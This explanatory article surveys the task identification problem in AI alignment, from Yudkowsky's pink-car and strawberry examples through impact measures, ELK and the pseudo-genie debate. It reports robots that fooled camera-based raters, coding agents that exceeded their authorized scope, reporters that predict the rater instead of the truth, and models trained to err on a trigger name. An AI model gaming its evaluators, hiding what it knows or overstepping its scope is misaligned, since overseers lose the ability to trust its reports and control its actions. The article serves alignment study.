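# The task identification problem: telling a bounded AGI which task is meant

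## What it means to give a bounded AGI a task

The task identification problem is how users can convey to a bounded AGI which outcomes count as carrying out an order. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and a bounded AGI is designed to take limited orders from its users. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named it in 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped to start.

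A standing example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists ways a powerful system could get this wrong. It might paint the cars white and put them under pink light, because white paint costs less. It might paint everything in the world pink to avoid missing anything that could possibly be a car. It might use self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. It might also run over anyone standing between the sprayer and a car.

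These failures have different causes. A system that counts white cars under a pink lamp as pink has the wrong concept of a pink car. A system with the right concept could still paint everything pink if it pursues a little more certainty whatever the side effects. A system runs people over because the order left out something its author cares about that is unrelated to cars or colours. Solving task identification in the narrow sense would fix only the first failure, and how much that helps depends on the other two.

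In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky defines a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie" and contrasts it with a Sovereign, an AGI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, since more effort always yields more paperclips. A goal concept is a rule that sorts states of the world into those that fulfil the goal and those that do not. For the pink cars, the rule should count a world of pink-painted cars as fulfilling the goal, but not the lamp trick.

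### The definition and the problems around it

Arbital's *Task identification problem*, the page that names the problem, is a one-paragraph stub that mainly serves as a heading for other pages. Yudkowsky last edited it on 23 March 2016, according to the copy on GreaterWrong. It defines the problem as communicating the next task to the AGI and "identifying which outcomes are considered as fulfilling the task". Yudkowsky says this seems "primarily a communication problem", then mentions two design choices that would make communication harder.

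As a precaution, designers might ban a bounded AGI from modelling human minds in any detail. The system then could not work out what its user probably meant by reasoning about what the user was thinking. A bounded AGI might also use a fixed, well-understood algorithm that can represent a task in only one way. If that way is a set of labelled cases, users must give examples and mark each one yes or no, as people did for the image classifiers of the time, and cannot explain the task in words.

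How much the users have to get across depends on where one draws the line around the problem. Take an order to give Sally a strawberry. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* covers the smallest version, in which the AGI has to learn that a real strawberry counts and a plastic or poisonous one does not. Yudkowsky sets aside philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is. People have a good enough sense of it as long as nobody is trying to fool them, and the difficulty lies in getting that sense into the machine. (Another of his strawberries, which an AGI has to put on a pedestal, illustrates what a label refers to.)

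An AGI with a perfect concept of strawberries could still rob someone to get one. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* lists three requirements for preventing this: the AGI can tell which outcomes fulfil the task, it can find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects, and the user can confirm by further questions that the plan is acceptable. Without that confirmation, a user who cannot tell a harmless plan from a harmful one has to rely on the AGI's claim that the plan is acceptable.

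Value identification is a still larger problem, that of specifying everything that makes an outcome good or bad, whether or not it involves strawberries. The problems are not perfectly nested, because safe plan identification requires solving part of value identification. The AGI needs a rough idea of which worlds its user would find acceptable once the task is over. Yudkowsky hopes that this part is small.

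That hope is one of his four reasons, on the Arbital page about task-directed AGI, for starting with tasks and leaving Sovereigns for later. Specifying "cure cancer" so that the patients survive without nasty side effects is still difficult, but it may take much less than a complete account of what is good. A task is also limited in space and time. The system needs only enough power for the task, so designers can limit its abilities, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The AGI can also ask its user about an ambiguous order before and during the work, provided it notices the ambiguity.

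He says that moving from Sovereigns to tasks might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also creates a moral hazard, since people who own a machine that carries out orders face temptation for as long as they use it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued with him in the comments on these pages, doubted that tasks are the easier problem.

### A cauldron to fill by one o'clock

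Getting a goal to stay bounded is harder than it looks. The usual illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice scene in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom goes on fetching water until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky analyses the scene on Arbital, and Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, built a talk at Google around it while he was executive director of MIRI. Suppose that Mickey sets a deadline of 1pm and that the broom runs on this utility function:

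U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

Filling the cauldron looks like a good example of a task. The cauldron takes up little space, nothing after 1pm counts, and no outcome can score higher than 1. Mickey gives no extra score for filling a second cauldron or overfilling the first.

The trouble arises because the broom can never be sure that it has scored 1. As an expected-utility maximizer, it chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. If p is the probability that the cauldron is full, that average is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p.

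Suppose, with invented numbers, that after one bucket the broom's cameras show the water at the line and p is 0.999. The missing 0.001 covers a slow leak, a faulty camera or a corrupted memory. A second bucket guards against some of these and raises p to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the utility function has no term for the labour of fetching a bucket or for a wet floor, so nothing offsets it. A third bucket might raise p to 0.99999. No evidence about the physical world justifies a probability of exactly 1 (statisticians know this as Cromwell's rule), so a further gain is always possible, and the broom pursues it with all the effort it can. Bounding the utility therefore does not limit the broom's effort. The deadline doesn't limit it either, because it only determines what counts towards the score, not how much the broom may do beforehand.

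A penalty for effort reduces only the kinds of effort it covers. If each bucket lowered the broom's utility by 0.001, the penalty for a second bucket would outweigh its benefit, and the broom would stop. But the broom would also have a reason to look for a hose, and Mickey would have to keep adding penalties for other things he minds. Soares makes the related point that the original score left out a number of other things Mickey cares about.

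Yudkowsky's fix keeps the utility function but changes the decision rule so that the broom accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Pouring one bucket has an expected utility of 0.999, so the broom can do that and stop. The rule does not rank the policies that pass, so the broom has no reason to keep looking for better ones. Yudkowsky tentatively thinks that this is finally a task.

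Flooding the workshop also satisfies the rule, with a probability of about 0.99999, so the rule gives the broom no reason to prefer the single bucket. The rule also doesn't restrict what the broom does afterward, so a policy that fills the cauldron on time and destroys the world at two o'clock is as acceptable as any other. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system with a bounded top-level goal may contain parts with unbounded goals, such as a subprocess that improves memory use as far as it can.

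The goal concept was correct throughout. Mickey wanted a cauldron at least 90% full by 1pm, and the broom was not mistaken about what "full" meant. Identifying the task correctly is therefore not enough. Soares lists three missing ingredients: not trying too hard (mild optimization), steering clear of absurd strategies (conservatism) and having no large unanticipated consequences (impact measures). Mild optimization and low impact are the most directly relevant to the flood.

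### Mild optimization

A mild optimizer does a task well enough and then stops. If its users want one car painted pink, it paints one car and does not keep working to become slightly more certain that it succeeded. The 0.95 rule permits this behaviour, but Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why permitting it is not enough. The rule also allows the system to rewrite itself as a maximizer or to build a second AGI that maximizes. The system might even build the second AGI to save effort, as a clever, lazy person might automate a chore. Yudkowsky calls the missing property reflective stability, meaning that a mild optimizer should reject successors and helpers that optimize harder than it does.

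He singles out the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while she was a researcher at MIRI, as partial progress. A quantilizer draws at random from, say, the best 1% of the outcomes that could come about by default, rather than aiming for the single best one. This makes any particular outcome at most a hundred times likelier than it was, so a disaster with a default chance of one in ten million rises to at most one in a hundred thousand. A maximizer that wrongly scored the disaster as a success could make it nearly certain.

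The same arithmetic limits the benefits, because a good result that was vanishingly unlikely by default stays unlikely. This is a problem if people want an AGI to do something unprecedented. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that quantilizing is quite what we want, and values it mainly as an example of an optimizer for which becoming a maximizer would not be equally acceptable.

### Low impact

Mildness limits how hard a system tries, but a system that barely tries can still do enormous damage if the easy plan is destructive. Yudkowsky therefore also wants the system to have low impact, which means doing the task while changing as little else as possible. Low impact is attractive because it is simple. An AGI may need only a measure of size to avoid big effects, whereas to avoid bad effects it has to know what people consider bad, which brings back value identification.

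Arbital's *Low impact* sets out a natural first attempt. Choose a policy π₀ that amounts to doing nothing. For any other policy π, compare the outcome with the one that doing nothing would have produced, and charge the AGI for the difference:

penalty(π) = E[distance(outcome under π₀, outcome under π)]

Here E is the expected value, and the distance might be the sum of how far each atom ends up from where it would otherwise have been. The AGI maximizes its expected utility minus some multiple of the penalty. This works well for the broom, because flooding the workshop takes it further from its untouched state than filling the cauldron does.

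The penalty works much less well for ambitious tasks. If an AGI cures cancer, fewer people die than if it had done nothing, and the penalty counts that as a deviation. The AGI can shrink the deviation by killing enough other people to restore the old death rate. A penalty on any change gives the AGI a reason to freeze everything within reach. A penalty on distance from the do-nothing outcome gives it a reason to force its surroundings onto the course they would have taken anyway, across whole galaxies if it can reach them. In the pink cars example, the owners' surprise is also an effect, which an AGI could reduce by tampering with their brains so that they never notice the paint.

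Yudkowsky describes other failures that are less gruesome and perhaps harder to catch. The weather is chaotic, so almost any act will eventually change the whole atmosphere. If the penalty has already reached its maximum, the AGI is penalized no more for deliberately steering a hurricane than for a trivial act. An early system with a crude model of the world would not notice this, so it would behave well in testing. Stuart Armstrong, who made several of the first proposals for impact measures, noticed a problem with pairs of AGIs that each stand ready to finish the other's work. Each calculates that the job would get done without it, so it scores its own impact as close to zero.

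Exempting every consequence of the finished task from the impact measure would allow patients to live and owners to notice their painted cars, but it would also allow replicating nanomachines to spread if the paint were made of them. Separating welcome consequences from unwelcome ones requires a value judgement, which measuring size was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky leaves open that somebody may find a more neutral dividing line. In the meantime, he suggests the more modest use of sorting a plan's effects by size so that operators can review the large ones. This seems safer, since operators can tolerate a list that flags too much, while a strong optimizer will look for gaps in a penalty.

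That is also why he wants mildness and low impact together. An AGI that minimizes its impact as far as it can will end up with whatever strange outcome scores lowest under the definition of impact. A mild AGI would reduce its impact to a fairly low level and stop.

### Impact measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have turned low impact into working algorithms, mostly for small simulated worlds. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalized an agent for making states unreachable. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalized actions that left it more or less able to pursue them than doing nothing would have. Their method, attainable utility preservation, assumes that an action affecting the agent's ability to pursue many different goals probably affects its ability to pursue the user's real goal too. The do-nothing baseline is still typical of this literature,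 according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limitations of Turner's method. It requires knowing the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version for language-model agents uses scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the weight as failures occur.

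*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most researchers have so far tested agents of that kind for side effects but have not trained against them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes one experiment with an explicit penalty, in which agents could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalizing the harmful favours cut the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty reduced some useful help even though the researchers had specified in advance which harm to penalize, which is easier than measuring impact in general.

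Companies have meanwhile instructed their models to keep their impact low. In the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, the company tells them to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones". A model told to clean up an inbox, for example, should offer to archive old promotional mail instead of deleting it. OpenAI also wants the user and the model to agree on a scope, which can list permitted tools and a maximum cost and must include a time after which the model stops. This comes close to Yudkowsky's definition of a task, but it does not include a neutral measure of impact. OpenAI explains side effects through examples, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, and relies on the model to recognize others. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in the details of vague instructions while keeping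 real-world side effects under control.

Coding agents write and run software on a user's computer. Users rarely list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the agent has to infer it. In the tests for *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless tasks led an agent to take unauthorized actions while also doing the job, and the usual benchmarks would count such runs as successes. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

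The wording of the order makes a large difference. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which removing an explicit statement of the authorized scope raised the rate at which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeded that scope from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey treats this as a sign that the agent matches a sentence in its instructions and does not infer the limits from the task. The sentence may equally have supplied information that a human contractor would also have needed.

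## Why labelled examples can point at the wrong thing

The broom started with the right goal concept because Mickey could write "at least 90% full by 1pm" into its utility function. Nobody knows how to write down "strawberry" that way. Users would have to teach the concept, and the most obvious way is with labelled examples. Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* that a capable AI could learn the wrong concept from them.

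The task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. During training, User1 places various objects on the pedestal. User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI receives the webcam images and a record of the button presses. After training, the AI has to supply the objects itself, while User2 continues to operate the button.

The AI could complete the task by buying a strawberry at the supermarket. A plastic strawberry that fools User2, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button, would also fit the labels. Adding a third person with an override button wouldn't solve the problem, since the AI could model and manipulate that person too.

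### Pixels, causes and the button

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* distinguishes two kinds of goal that an AI might learn from a webcam. A sensory goal is about the pixels, and the AI could achieve it by holding a photograph of a strawberry in front of the lens. A causal goal is about whatever produced the pixels, so the photograph wouldn't achieve it. Almost everything people want from an AI is causal.

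A causal goal is still not enough, because a label has many causes. In slightly shortened form, Yudkowsky's chain runs:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 puts it on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The users mean the strawberry, but the AI's evidence comes from the button. A concept about a later link in the chain from the strawberry to the button can use everything known about the earlier links, since being a strawberry is a large part of what gets the button pressed. It can also account for errors along the way. If User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, a theory of button presses that includes the banana peel can predict that label, but no theory of strawberries can.

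An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose User2 labels 1,000 objects and gets 5 wrong, each time because plastic fruit fooled her. One standard way to compare hypotheses is to count the bits needed to state each one, add the bits needed to record the labels with its help, and choose the smallest total. A label to which the hypothesis gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. For "strawberry, with a 0.5% error rate", the labels cost:

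5 × log₂(1/0.005) + 995 × log₂(1/0.995) ≈ 38.2 + 7.2 ≈ 45 bits

A hypothesis that predicts every button press needs no bits to encode the labels, so it is preferred if it takes fewer than 45 extra bits to state.

That is less than six characters of plain text, far too little to describe a person from scratch. But an AI that already had a detailed model of User2 would only need to refer to it, which might take few bits. This is why Yudkowsky thinks the problem may appear late, when an AI that understood only strawberries during development comes to understand User2 as well. More labels of the same quality make the problem worse, because the gap grows to about 450 bits with 10,000 of them. A hypothesis that doesn't involve psychology could also win, since "looks like a strawberry from where User2 sits" would predict all 1,000 labels too.

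The calculation assumes that the errors have a pattern. If User2's five errors had been random slips, a model of her would have predicted the labels no better than "strawberry" did. Yudkowsky defends the assumption in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), saying that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If User2 had made no errors, both hypotheses would fit the labels perfectly and the learner would favour the simpler one. That could be "strawberry", but the labels wouldn't guarantee it.

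An AI that was unsure which concept its users meant could test a case on which its hypotheses disagree, such as a plastic strawberry. If the AI puts one on the pedestal and User2 presses the button, the result counts against "strawberry". To separate "User2 thinks it is a strawberry" from "something presses the button", the AI could press the button itself while the pedestal is empty, but that result would also favour "something presses the button". No experiment of this kind can count against that hypothesis, because the AI receives every answer through the button.

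### Robots that only looked successful

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a mild case. People chose which of two short video clips was closer to the goal, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues attribute this to the raters' single viewpoint in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

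Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's account, passed on a similar story in a comment on Arbital. Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher, had told him about a robot that learned to recognize success at a task, which he thought was putting a block into a slot. The robot then held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. The robot's own classifier, rather than a person, wrongly counted this as success. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed the problem by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints.

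AI raters have similar weaknesses. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested models that watch video and score a robot's progress, and reports that some robots learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the model confidently rated the task a success. In one test from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 still raised its score to full progress. That was an ordinary rating error, but a robot in training could learn to exploit it.

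Better sensors fixed both of the earlier robots. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, doubt that this will keep working as AI systems become more capable, and they sketch an alternative. A person puts a sandwich in a room, and the AI stores its estimate of the state of the world at that moment as G. It then scores any other state S by how close it is to G:

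U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Here φ reduces a state to a few numbers, chosen to predict what the AI would observe after various actions. A photograph of a sandwich and a real sandwich may look the same now, but they would look different if the AI moved the camera, so φ should give them different values. The scheme fails if the AI connects its inputs to a simulation that shows a realistic sandwich whatever the AI does. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly over time. Just before entering the simulation, the AI could still look around and find no sandwich, so that state should be far from G. The state just after would then have to be far from G too. They left formalizing and testing the idea to future work.

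### Narrow concepts, questions and a ban on User2

Another remedy is a conservative concept, a simple category boundary that admits as few things as possible beyond the examples given. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rule "odd numbers" fits, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits far fewer numbers. An AI that also made conservative plans would get the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket that User1 used, and would have little reason to manufacture a plastic one.

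Yudkowsky says of a similar example that conservatism doesn't necessarily solve everything. He, Taylor and colleagues also doubt whether "conservative concept" is a natural category, since the narrowest possible concept would include only the training examples, so the AI could never make anything new. In the worked example, five of the objects labelled as strawberries were plastic, and a narrow boundary around the positive examples may well include them.

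The AI could also ask a person about cases where its hypotheses disagree. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a classifier that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had really learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. An AI that noticed both explanations could ask how to label a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. In one formal version, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the system keeps every hypothesis that still fits the examples and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and a person supplies the label. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees hold only if one of those hypotheses is correct.

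*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this that worked on real robots, which draped cloth, shelved books and pushed mugs onto coasters. Each robot learned from a classifier that scored camera images as successes or failures. Without precautions, robots tend to find images that such classifiers wrongly score as successes. Each robot therefore showed its user the images rated most likely to be successes and asked whether they were. Asking about these images worked better than asking about the ones the classifier was least sure of, because robots exploit false successes, which are always high-scoring images. Between 25 and 75 questions per training run were enough.

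The user still answered by looking at a picture, so this method catches only mistakes the user can see. Yudkowsky has the same worry about asking in general. If the AI asks by producing a plastic strawberry and waiting to see whether the user presses the button, it repeats the misleading experiment. He thinks the AI may have to describe the rival concepts in words, or describe a hypothetical object from several views, in enough detail for the user to recognize it as plastic.

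His more specialized proposal is to forbid concepts that involve User2. The AI would look for a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the button, leaving out User2's mind and any force on the button. A ban on modelling human minds, which designers might want anyway, would partly achieve this, but the AI could still learn that physical pressure on the button produces labels.

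Yudkowsky doubts that the prohibition would hold. Because the forbidden concept predicts the labels best, a strong learner would tend to rebuild it from permitted parts. It might define a strawberry by some extremely complicated property of the object that amounts to "would fool User2". He suggests fixing the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough, or forcing all reasoning about User2 into a part of the model that designers can monitor. He thinks the problem "doesn't seem impossible to navigate", and proposes testing solutions in a toy world where the rater makes regular mistakes and the AI can reach the button.

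### What in the AI's model is a strawberry?

Even when an AI's goal concerns the right link in the chain, the AI's model of the world must contain something for the goal to refer to. *Ontology identification* isolates this difficulty with the diamond maximizer, an imaginary program with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, so the example avoids the separate problem of conveying complicated human values.

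Suppose the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic building blocks, and the AI later discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no separate entry for carbon atoms, so a goal stated in terms of carbon atoms no longer refers to anything in it. Carbon atoms had always had six protons in the nucleus, which is how Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines them. But programmers can supply that definition only if they already know about protons, and the AI may discover physics that they don't know. Ontology identification means finding what in the new model corresponds to what the programmers meant.

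John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, extended the worry to people's own concepts in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they can only infer, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy. In statistical terms, these are latent variables in a person's model of the world. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. Because they rank a world low if its news shows mass graves but miss a genocide that no picture shows, the AI concludes that they want killings kept out of the news.

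More pictures would not fully solve this, because some of what people care about may not exist. Someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model of the world will be wrong about the world, but a better model may contain nothing that the wish refers to. Wentworth is more hopeful about ordinary objects. Trees form a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and he expects that even an alien would recognize it. The same is presumably true of strawberries. Still, he thinks the conceptual difficulty lies in pointing an AI at the right thing, not in the values themselves. If he is right, asking for a single task instead of all human values does not remove that difficulty.

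### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

If the AI knows that the strawberry is plastic, perhaps it could tell its users. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI to do that. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarizes their main example, a diamond in a vault with automated defences. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show if the defences follow a given plan, and a planner searches for plans after which the camera still shows the diamond. Some of these plans put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The model has to represent the screen to predict the image, so in some sense it "knows" about the trick.

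The researchers then train a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the prediction model knows. Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. In an ordinary case, both answer yes. After a theft hidden by a faked image, the translator answers no and the simulator still answers yes. People can label the ordinary case correctly, but that label doesn't distinguish the two reporters. The theft case would distinguish them, but people would label it incorrectly because they believe the camera.

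One proposed fix rewarded reporters whose answers varied more with the state of the prediction model, since a human simulator ignores whatever people cannot see. The Alignment Research Center found that a simulator can still earn this reward. It can use the model's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, which makes its answers vary more without making them more truthful.

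Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. If the rater makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will predict the rater instead of answering honestly. User2's plastic fruit is such a case. If the rater makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the rater, provided the training method doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so ontology identification is a further problem.

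Their impossibility result covers training that depends only on what an agent does, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent. Researchers do this with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever, for example, the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers often recovered the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly found that probes were more accurate about hidden facts in games than the models' own statements were.

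The gap may be narrower in stronger models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed about a case from many of their responses. For the best models, a single directly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of that inferred belief. This is encouraging evidence of consistency, but a model that consistently gave the answers its raters would give could also score well.

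Probes don't fully escape the labelling problem either. If researchers train a probe on cases where they know the answer, "true" and "what a person would believe" usually coincide, as they do for the reporter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that some methods find truth-related patterns without labels, and proposes a different use of what a model knows. During training, developers tell the model how good its evaluator is, over a range from poor to strong. Once it is in use, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In the strawberry example, this would mean telling the AI how easily each User2 could be fooled and hoping that it extrapolates to a User2 who is never fooled.

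### Does the reward have to define the goal?

Yudkowsky stated the general problem in item 19 of his 2022 list. Developers train AI systems with rewards, sensory inputs and loss functions (measures of how far an output is from the desired one). He says nobody knows how to use these to make a system's goal refer to particular things in its environment rather than to relatively shallow functions of its sense data and rewards. A system's goal might end up referring to something in the world by accident, as people's goals partly do. But no webcam image guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe, so a powerful system that pursued the right image could be lethal.

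Alexander Turner, who worked on attainable utility preservation, thinks this misunderstands what reward is for. He says that "reward chisels cognition", meaning that it changes how a system thinks and doesn't have to describe what the system should want. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although lifted paws are not the aim. On this view, developers don't need a function of webcam images that is safe to maximize. Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a system care reliably about its sense data or its reward, either, so he rejects item 19's assumption that a system will do so by default.

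Yudkowsky and Turner disagree partly about how training selects a concept. Yudkowsky describes the best possible classifier in the limit of advanced intelligence. A learner that always found the shortest total description would behave as in the 45-bit example. Turner focuses on what a particular training process builds along the way. A system that came to value strawberries early in training might keep that value once it understood User2, and even steer its later training to protect it. Turner does not consider this an airtight argument for safety.

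The theorem about a rater who makes no mistakes in training is compatible with Turner's view, because it assumes a training method that favours none of the equally capable agents, and real methods may favour some. User2's five mistakes are harder to reconcile with his view. A system that cared about real strawberries would lose points on each mistake, and training would push it at least slightly towards counting plastic ones. Turner accepts that feedback can instil values nobody wanted, and regards that as the central difficulty.

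## Whether a bounded task is easier to convey than human values

Human values look even harder to convey than a strawberry, which is the main reason to start with tasks. Yudkowsky's usual example of a task is making a burrito. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes the aim as a burrito that is real, not a lookalike, and isn't poisonous. In the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky argues that a conservative, low-impact AGI could make one without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He considers this plausibly "a LOT easier" than predicting people fully and correctly, "though still not easy".

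Yudkowsky makes the same comparison between two whole systems. One takes short-term orders, avoids unnecessary side effects, describes its plans so that people can check them, and then waits for the next request. The other is a Sovereign, which acts on its own judgement. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the Sovereign is much harder to build. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AGI to do anything its makers specify, in which case going from tasks to a Sovereign might add only 1% to the difficulty.

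### Learning what the user would approve

Christiano's alternative is an act-based agent, which does what it predicts its user would instruct or approve in the short term. If the user says "paint all the cars pink", the agent treats the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. Progress on the painting counts in a step's favour, and running someone over counts against it. Most of the problems Arbital lists separately then become considerations in a single judgement, which the agent learns from people. For example, if people reject plans with huge side effects, the agent should learn to avoid such effects.

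Christiano gives several reasons for starting this way. It turns vague philosophical questions into technical ones about how to earn more reward in some training environment. Hand-coding has a worse record than learning. Later researchers will also have better learning algorithms, so people today should concentrate on whatever learning can't solve. He would accept working on pieces by hand once it was clear which ones were hard to learn.

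Yudkowsky does not object to trying both approaches in parallel. In a reply on Arbital, he worries that nobody may be able to settle the disagreement before failure becomes fatal. Christiano can say that more predictive power will fix any failures in simple learning systems, while Yudkowsky can dismiss a toy model that learns a concept perfectly because its test problems were too similar to its training problems.

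### The pseudo-genie

Christiano also has an argument that starts from Yudkowsky's own design. Suppose someone has built a task-directed AGI that behaves safely as long as a person gives it orders and answers its questions. Now suppose that whenever the AGI would consult the person, it does so only with a small probability, and otherwise predicts what the person would have said and carries on as if they had said it. Christiano calls the modified AGI a pseudo-genie. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a similar arrangement, in which the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time and consults a person only on heads.

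Christiano argues that if the original AGI is safe, the pseudo-genie can fail catastrophically only by predicting the person wrongly. He calls this his weak claim. His strong claim is that, with a sensible user, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause such a failure. Using predictions instead of consulting people also saves a great deal of labour, because an AGI that needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision soon becomes impractical, especially if those people need advice from other AI systems that are also waiting for human decisions.

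Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepts the weak claim, "so long as nothing goes wrong". One thing that could go wrong is that a person who has actually answered 99 earlier questions may answer the hundredth differently from someone seeing a question for the first time. He also expects that most task-directed AGIs worth building couldn't reliably predict their users at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail there. An AGI whose designers forbid it to model human minds could hardly make such predictions.

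Christiano's pseudo-genie argument therefore doesn't show that building a safe task-directed AGI requires good predictions of people. He assumes a safe AGI and works out what it could do if it also predicted people well. To support the claim that safety requires those predictions, he relies on a separate intuition. He doesn't see how an AGI could follow an order like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call a harm.

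Yudkowsky's answer is to have the AGI keep its impact low, and he accepts that this would cause some needless caution and checks with the user. But impact measures also involve value judgements, which supports Christiano's doubt, at least where the AGI has to act on the measure without a person reviewing the result.

### Are wrong predictions catastrophic?

Christiano expects some wrong predictions about what people want, but he expects most of the resulting failures to be harmless because they "don't look malignant". A system that misjudges a preference does something unwanted for a while, which he regards as an ordinary mistake. He worries about a catastrophe caused by a capable system pursuing goals that are alien to people.

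For example, he fully expects that a pseudo-genie would not predict him giving instructions that would predictably kill him, and he thinks it could get this right without a complete account of human values or a subtle definition of dying. He also thinks a classifier could catch most instructions that a user would vigorously object to, if developers trained it to flag even a 1% chance of such an objection. He sets aside the difficulty that the AI might believe it was in a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user, which could make its predictions wildly wrong.

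Yudkowsky replies with an example of ten barrels that a person can see inside but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white ones. The mistake seems absurd to the person, but the guess was reasonable given the data. An AI might likewise predict its user's objections correctly in every familiar case but miss the one that matters in a new case. Yudkowsky thinks this is why people should stay involved.

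He also worries about small errors that add up. Suppose that a user makes some vital remark in about one round of orders in a hundred. In any given round, the most likely prediction is that the user won't make it, so a system that always acts on the most likely prediction will never take the remark into account. If the rounds are independent, a real user would make it at least once in a hundred rounds with a probability of:

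1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A system could match that figure by sampling its predictions in proportion to their probability. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer instead that the remark would become very likely by the hundredth round. He therefore also imagined a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. With the 0.001% coin, a real person would answer in only about ten of those million rounds.

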